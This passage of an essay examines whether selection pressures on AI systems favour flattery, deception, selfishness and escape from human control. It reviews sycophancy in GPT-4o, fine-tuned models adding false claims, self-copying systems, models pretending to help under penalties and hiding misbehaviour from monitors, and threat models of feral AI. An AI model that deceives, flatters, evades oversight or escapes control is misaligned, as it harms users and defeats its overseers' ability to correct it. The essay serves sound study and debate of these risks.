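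ChatGPT's thumbs-up button may encourage flattery more than the average source of ratings, because the user who presses it also wrote the question. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training produces more flattery when the same person does both, since that person is the one who holds the mistaken belief.

They also work out the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, the penalty would cancel the factor of 1.5. But a program has to recognize such answers, and a model trained against it may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

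### Training for an audience

Flattery is only one way to win approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal histories, chose between them. The model learned to imitate the version most readers preferred and, in a second method, also learned to predict their comments.

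A stronger model, GPT-4o, checked the results for misconduct. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged before training and after training by the second method.

| Conduct | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False claims in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
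| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, although the prompts told the models to stay truthful. A trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In another example, a report of at least 78 deaths in a bombing became 80. Real people also chose the trained Llama's sales texts in 520 of 925 comparisons. That test measured only preference, so it does not show that the false claims were the reason for their choices.

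The increases are less dramatic than they sound as percentages. Disinformation rose by 189 per cent in Qwen's posts, but from a very low level, and it fell in Llama's. Qwen's false sales claims rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024 pitches, but its success with the simulated buyers hardly improved, so there is little sign that the buyers were rewarding them. When El and Zou described the readers by age, income and similar facts instead of life histories, populism and false sales claims still rose on average. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

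The comparison was also with untrained models rather than models trained on randomly chosen messages. The market experiment shows why this matters, because its neutral agents may have changed without any selection. Together with the GPT-4o episode, the results make it likely that misleading people sometimes adds to fitness, as Harris's theorem requires. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the audience and what it can check.

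### Objective criteria in place of human judgement

Harris proposes allocating computing power to programs according to their scores on a well-defined computational task, rather than letting human evaluators decide. A program would then gain nothing by charming or misleading people. He grants that specification gaming would remain, and claims only that the change would remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators.

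The token market had an objective criterion of this kind, a count of tokens, and none of its agents got ahead by deceiving anybody. Even so, by the end they were giving wrong answers nine times out of ten. The market that fined agents for errors had an equally objective criterion, and it produced agents that were right 94 per cent of the time. The two markets differed in the sign of the covariance between accuracy and fitness, and replacing a human judge with an objective measure does not determine that sign.

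Charging for both tokens and errors might have helped, and Pilgrim and colleagues suggest such an experiment. Based on a rough calculation from their averages, at one unit per token, an agent like those at the end of the first market would pay about 30 units a question in fines and 443 for tokens. One like those at the end of the second would pay about 450 in fines and 160 for tokens. The more accurate agent is therefore cheaper, at 473 units against 610. If a token cost more than about 1.5 units, however, the less accurate agent would be cheaper, and selection would favour it despite the fines. The designer of an objective criterion therefore has to set the right prices as well as choose the right things to charge for.

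Correlated traits also weaken the narrower claim about deception, because Harris's proof treats ability and deception as independent. If the designs that score best on an objective task also tend to mislead people best, selecting on the task will increase deception even though deception isn't rewarded, just as the charge for tokens reduced accuracy. The correlation could equally be negative. The model trained to write insecure code showed that seemingly separate traits can be linked, but the theorem doesn't determine the direction of such a link.

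Many jobs also have no objective score. A program can check the product of two five-digit numbers, but not whether a grieving user got good advice. For such jobs, it is useful to distinguish quick approval from more considered human judgement. Users who tried the flattering GPT-4o quickly approved of it, and the company's automated evaluations generally looked good, but testers who had spent time with it had doubts. Without human judgement, the company would have lost its only warning. OpenAI later planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which favours considered judgement because people who enjoy flattery today may see it differently after acting on it.

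A developer can also look for unwanted covariances before selecting anything. The neutral agents in the market experiment faced no prices, but those that used fewer tokens were already much less accurate. Anyone who had measured both traits could have predicted that charging for tokens would reduce accuracy. This works only for traits that somebody thinks to measure. When OpenAI approved the April update, its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for flattery.

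## Whether selection would make machines selfish

Selection favoured brevity in the market experiment and flattery in GPT-4o. Both are bad for users, but neither threatens humanity. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, expects competition to favour much worse traits. He argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most successful AI systems will probably deceive people, seek power and become hard to switch off.

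### Hendrycks's argument

Reduced to its steps, the argument is:

1. AI systems differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others, so selection acts on them.
2. Companies and countries that hand more decisions to AI, under looser restrictions, will beat those that don't. Competition will therefore decide which systems spread, whatever individual developers want.
3. Selection usually favours selfish behaviour, which spreads an organism's own information, often at the expense of others.
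4. People cooperate partly because they need one another, but very capable AI systems may eventually not need people.
5. The most influential AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, and if they are also more intelligent than people, people may lose control of them.

AI systems can clearly meet the conditions for selection, although Hendrycks interprets one of them, inheritance, loosely. A company that trains a model from scratch usually reuses data and designs that worked before, and he counts this as inheritance. He also counts copying a competitor. For example, Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product.

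Competition might favour bad conduct. Suppose two companies use AI agents to run their sales. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. Hendrycks expects the less scrupulous agent to do better, because it has more options. If an illegal shortcut earns $50,000 and carries a one in ten chance of a $200,000 fine, it brings in $30,000 on average. The law-abiding company then loses business until it loosens its own agent's instructions. But the less scrupulous agent's advantage depends on weak enforcement. If the chance of a fine were three in ten, the shortcut would lose $10,000 on average.

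A system can also become hard to switch off without anyone designing it that way. A company is more likely to remove a system it can easily do without than one it relies on for its daily operations, even if the system it keeps has no desire to survive.

Hendrycks defines selfishness by behaviour, not intention. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. The fluke has no plan, but flukes that do this leave more descendants. Hendrycks says an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly in this sense.

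The definition avoids speculation about what machines want, but it makes the third step look stronger than it is. If selfish behaviour is whatever spreads a system's own information, selection favours it by definition, and a calculator that sells well because it is accurate is selfish. The alarming conclusion requires behaviour that spreads a system by harming people. Whether harmful systems spread fastest depends on who or what selects them.

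Hendrycks finds evidence of the danger in the history of AI. Deep Blue followed rules that engineers could inspect, but deep learning produced more capable programs that engineers understood less well. Language models acquired abilities that nobody had planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to explain how to build a bomb. This history shows that developers will give up some safety for performance, but not that the more opaque systems succeeded by acting selfishly.

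### From blind to directed selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can meet the conditions for selection. Cocker spaniels can meet them too, yet they don't try to dominate anyone. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection and then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

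Boudry and Friederich use a framework by Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He compares populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately offspring inherit their parents' traits and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich add how much intelligent agents direct the process, which they consider the most important difference between AI and wild animals.

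| | Wild animals | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mostly small, random changes | Often large, planned changes |
| Inheritance | Mostly from parents | Also from rivals and older designs |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

Dogs show that selection can be ruthless and still favour gentleness. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and when a dog attacks someone, they often kill it or prevent it from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates, but today's AI systems are fully domesticated. OpenAI built GPT-5, which did not evolve from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild.

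The comparison with domestication shows that selection need not produce selfishness, but it does not show that domesticated machines will be safe. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, noting that people have bred dogs to fight and that an army could select AI systems for killing. People can also produce harmful traits by accident, as when breeders selected bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

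A clever machine might also work out what its breeders want and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a machine would already have to be selfish, so the objection is circular. But deception does not require a selfish motive. In Harris's model it spreads whenever it gets a program more computing power, and Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to stop copying during tests without wanting anything. Boudry and Friederich's better reply is that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The dispute is therefore partly about how well developers can detect selfishness.

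### Safety in competitive markets

Competition does not always make products less safe. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because of regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer and causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents.

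Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate. Engineers can list the main ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for such a list. Engineers also understand neural networks less well than they understand aircraft. They reply that farmers bred plants for centuries without knowing about genes, though they admit that this produced some poisonous potatoes.

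Another difference is who suffers the harm. A passenger who picks a careless airline risks her own life, so she has a good reason to choose a safe one. But if a company's AI sales agent cheats the public, the company may be pleased with it. Companies that buy such agents then select for the harmful trait, and the victims have to rely on the law.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist shutdown. Their example is Robotic Park, a scenario imagined by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight for control of a factory that makes more robots. They add that very intelligent systems might escape human control and plan their own evolution, in which case selection still wouldn't be blind. This is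 not very reassuring, since such systems would choose successors by their own criteria, which might not include human welfare.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about "evolvable AI" in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines this as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment without human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domestication and going feral, so both sides make the same distinction.

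They also agree that human-level intelligence gets too much attention in the debate. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the three researchers' view that evolvable AI might be dangerous long before it reached that level. Viruses, after all, do great damage without any intelligence.

Evolving software might also adapt faster than viruses. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by copying genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* says a language model might similarly work out which abilities it needed to survive, then find the code for them and add it to itself. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore want people to keep complete, centralized control over the reproduction of AI systems.

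TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports that the experts want complete control because they think any imperfect attempt at it will select for escape. Suppose a security team regularly deletes unauthorized copies of a program and misses 1 per cent of them. One copy in a thousand has a mutation that raises its chance of escaping to 10 per cent. If all the survivors multiply equally between sweeps, the mutants make up about 1 per cent of the population after one sweep, 9 per cent after two and half after three, so the team would have bred a program that is harder to find. This can only happen if unauthorized copies exist and differ in ways that their offspring inherit.

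### Disagreements about fact and caution

Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but thought the three researchers had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that AI systems had already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and had broken into other computers to make unauthorized copies.

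Müller and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems' ability to copy themselves did not evolve. Evolution also requires variation, so Boudry and Friederich consider most computer viruses a marginal case of natural selection. An agent that rewrote its own instructions and passed the changes to its copies would be much closer to a clear case. It would also need enough computing power for many generations, and a large model cannot easily run unnoticed on someone's laptop. Boudry seems right that today's systems are domesticated, but the experiments make escape more plausible than it was when no system could copy itself.

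The two sides also disagree about how well people can judge the systems they breed. Müller and colleagues argue that nobody will understand the inner workings of complex systems, so people will have to judge them by their behaviour. They add that behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. Suppose a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day.

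In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also judged animals by appearance and behaviour, without knowing about genes. The comparison understates the problem of scale, because a breeder who misses a vicious streak may have one bad litter, whereas a developer who misses a fault may put it into millions of copies at once.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could gain power over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. Boudry thinks current language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose markings fool birds leaves more offspring, so its deception serves its genes, but he says a deployed model's future copying does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

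That claim is too strong. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because users responded well to it, so telling people what they want to hear can affect which models spread. Boudry would point out that people still ran that selection. But whether a lie served the chatbot's interests hardly matters to someone who lost her savings because of it.

The rest of the dispute is about how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and say that if the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome in that range.

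Boudry objects that caution can also cause deaths. Opposition to nuclear power led people to burn more fossil fuel, and the resulting air pollution caused tens of thousands of early deaths. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. People who consider only the worst outcome also treat a one in ten chance of disaster the same as a one in ten billion chance. But the end of civilization would be permanent, unlike a pause in vaccination. Boudry grants that a sufficiently likely catastrophe would outweigh even enormous benefits, but he doubts that AI experts know enough about biology and psychology to predict which systems will have goals of their own.

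Their positions are closer in practice than this suggests, since Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. Someone who thinks feral AI is decades away can still support the ban, because few useful products need to copy themselves without permission. Complete central control would have much greater drawbacks. For example, it might prevent people from downloading and copying models whose weights are now public.

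### Rules for detecting evolution

A regulator who wants to keep AI in the breeder category needs to know when a system is leaving it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers to check for five properties:

- The system can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It has ways to vary, for instance by rewriting its own code or merging with another model.
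- Some versions do better than others, because of rewards, market success or skill at avoiding controls.
- It can reach the outside world through a browser, cloud computers, robots or an organization's software.

Suppose an AI customer-service agent rewrites its instructions every night and keeps the version that earned the best ratings. Its instructions vary, persist and undergo selection, but people still control its reproduction if only the company can start new copies. If the company lets it rent cloud computers and launch copies there, it could begin to evolve without supervision.

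Rana and Singh also want developers of powerful agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, including changes to its memory and tools. They say agents should not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and people should be able to revoke any variant. These rules would probably be easier to enforce than a rule against deception, because an inspector can check whether an agent has permission to rent a server. But most are simple prohibitions, and they don't specify how much variation, or how many generations, would make a permitted system dangerous.

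### Helping people as insurance

Boudry takes some comfort in parasites almost never killing off their whole host population. Tierra's parasites also declined when hosts became scarce. Samuel Butler similarly expected machines to treat us kindly because they would need us. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a mathematical model to find out when that expectation is justified.

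The model follows lineages of AI systems whose copies share the same weights and infrastructure. Each copy either helps people or uses all its resources to reproduce. Lo and Zhao call these actions aligned and self-directed, and lineages differ in the share of their copies that help. In its simplest form, the model works as follows:

1. In a normal generation, helping reduces the number of copies a system leaves by a fraction c.
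2. With probability p, a shared failure, such as a faulty update or a power cut, hits the whole lineage.
3. After a failure, people restore each helpful copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they restore only the helpful ones, and if s is 1/2, conduct makes no difference.
4. The lineage may also be able to restore itself. Its capacity to do so, as a fraction of people's capacity, is h.

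Suppose that copies that help multiply 10 per cent more slowly, and that a failure happens in one generation out of 50. After a failure, copies survive only if people restore them, and people restore only the ones that help. Over 50 generations, a lineage that never helps dies out. A lineage that always helps loses nothing in the failure but grows 10 per cent more slowly in the other 49 generations. If a fifth of a lineage's copies help, it loses 80 per cent of them in the failure but grows only 2 per cent more slowly in the other generations. It ends up about 13 times as large as the lineage that always helps.

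Helping is therefore a form of insurance, and a lineage grows fastest if it buys a limited amount. When s is above 1/2, the best share of helpful copies is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1),

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is smaller when people seldom restore self-directed copies by mistake, and the third is smaller when the lineage depends more on people. The table uses the same cost and failure rate as the example and gives the best share in per cent.

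| Accuracy of human targeting (s) | No self-restoration | Self-restoration at 10% of human capacity | Self-restoration at 20% of human capacity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If people's accuracy is below about 85.5 per cent, selection eliminates helping even when the lineage depends entirely on them. If the lineage's own capacity exceeds about 20 per cent of people's, selection eliminates helping however accurate people are. Domestication is therefore enough only if people can tell which systems deserve their support, which is doubtful because complex systems are hard to judge by their behaviour.

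Making people richer would also not be enough for selection to favour helpful machines. People might spend the money on data centres, but selfish lineages could use those too, so the helpful ones would give up resources and gain no advantage. One remedy would be to tie each machine's reproduction to particular people. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines devices that pass their algorithms to the devices of their owners' children, so that selection could act on person and machine as a unit. A device that helped its owner's family would then also help its own lineage.

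Rewards in normal times work better than rescue after failures. At 95 per cent accuracy, a reward of slightly more than 11 per cent of a copy's normal output makes up for the 10 per cent it loses by helping, and the best share rises from 15 to 100 per cent. Customers already reward AI systems this way by paying for them, but they pay for what helps them, while the model's helpful action has to benefit people in general.

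### How growth and autonomy erode the advantage

Even if selection favours helping people at first, the conditions for that may not last. A lineage could instead use its resources to learn to restore itself. Suppose accuracy is 95 per cent, helping takes 10 per cent of output, and people can restore one copy for each copy that qualifies. Each unit of output given up to help people then brings 9 units of restoration. If self-restoration brings more than 9 units for the same output, selection switches to it completely and helping stops.

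Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's share of that help falls as the AI population grows. At 95 per cent accuracy, helping disappears once a copy's own capacity reaches about 13 per cent of the human help available to it. A lineage that starts at 1 per cent would reach this level after growing about thirteenfold. Helping disappears permanently only if the AI population can also keep growing without human restoration.

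People may stop checking too. Careful evaluation takes time and money, while people who do none of it can still benefit from better-behaved machines. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as an inherited human trait and show that selection among people eliminates it if everyone shares the benefits equally. In practice, inspectors would probably lose their funding long before selection reduced their number of descendants, but the incentive to leave the work to others is the same.

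Selection can also favour some helping, but too little for people to survive. If at least a tenth of AI copies must help to keep the human population from eventually declining, people's accuracy must exceed 91.5 per cent instead of 85.5. This assumes no self-restoration and the same cost and failure rate as before.

In the model, AI that depends entirely on people cannot drive them to extinction, because fewer people can restore fewer machines and the AI population shrinks too. If AI can restore itself, human decline weakens its reason to help people, which can speed up the decline. Human growth can have the opposite effect. People survived in 52 per cent of 1,000 simulations that had identical starting conditions but different random failures. Lo and Zhao show one run in which five early failures slowed the AI population's growth enough for people to survive, and another with only one early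 failure in which people died out.

### When penalties reward pretence

People can also control reproduction directly by refusing to deploy systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao compare four kinds of system under such a policy: those that help, those that are openly selfish, those that pretend to help, and those that escape human control and reproduce outside it. In their example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. The evaluators misjudge a tenth of the helpful and openly selfish systems, but pretending and escaping always succeed. The table shows how many copies each kind leaves for every 100 that a selfish system would leave without penalty.

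| Kind of system | 10% penalty | 30% penalty | 90% penalty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Openly selfish | 91 | 73 | 19 |
| Helpful | 89 | 87 | 82 |
| Pretends to help | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Escapes control | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Helpful systems do best only when the penalty for selfishness is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the penalty is lighter, a selfish system loses less by accepting it than it would by helping. A heavier penalty deters open selfishness, but it also punishes helpful systems that the evaluators misjudge, and systems that only pretend to be helpful do better.

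Strong penalties don't always backfire. In this example, no penalty would be too harsh if the evaluators made mistakes in fewer than about 5.6 per cent of cases. But if pretending were easier than helping, no penalty would make genuine help the best strategy. A regulator would therefore gain more from improving tests and making pretence harder than from increasing punishment. There is some evidence that the danger is real. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which training penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid it instead of stopping.

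The effects of successful control may not last. Suppose people stop enforcing the rules and restore machines regardless of how they behaved. If helping reduces a machine's reproduction by 5 per cent per generation, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation, a lineage that always helps shrinks in that time to about 8 per cent of its previous size relative to one that never helps.

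### Assumptions behind the insurance

The insurance argument works only if copies fail together but decide independently whether to help. If all the copies in a lineage made the same choice in each generation, mixing would have no advantage. The lineage in the earlier example would then do best by never helping, given 95 per cent accuracy and no self-restoration. Real copies share their weights, so they may make the same choice in similar situations, though different users put them in different situations.

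The systems in the model also don't plan ahead or try to influence their evaluators. A more sophisticated machine might help people only until it could restore itself. Lo and Zhao leave out such strategies and the companies that decide which systems to run. Nobody has good estimates of the failure rate, how much a system gives up by helping, or how accurate human judgement is. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

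The most doubtful assumption is that people restore individual copies based on how each one behaved. When a faulty update breaks a model, engineers repair the shared weights, which fixes every copy, as Lo and Zhao note elsewhere in the paper. People are more likely to judge the model as a whole, as Anthropic did when it kept Claude Opus 3 available because of its character. A lineage's survival would then depend on its overall reputation, and the formula for the best share of helpful copies would no longer apply.
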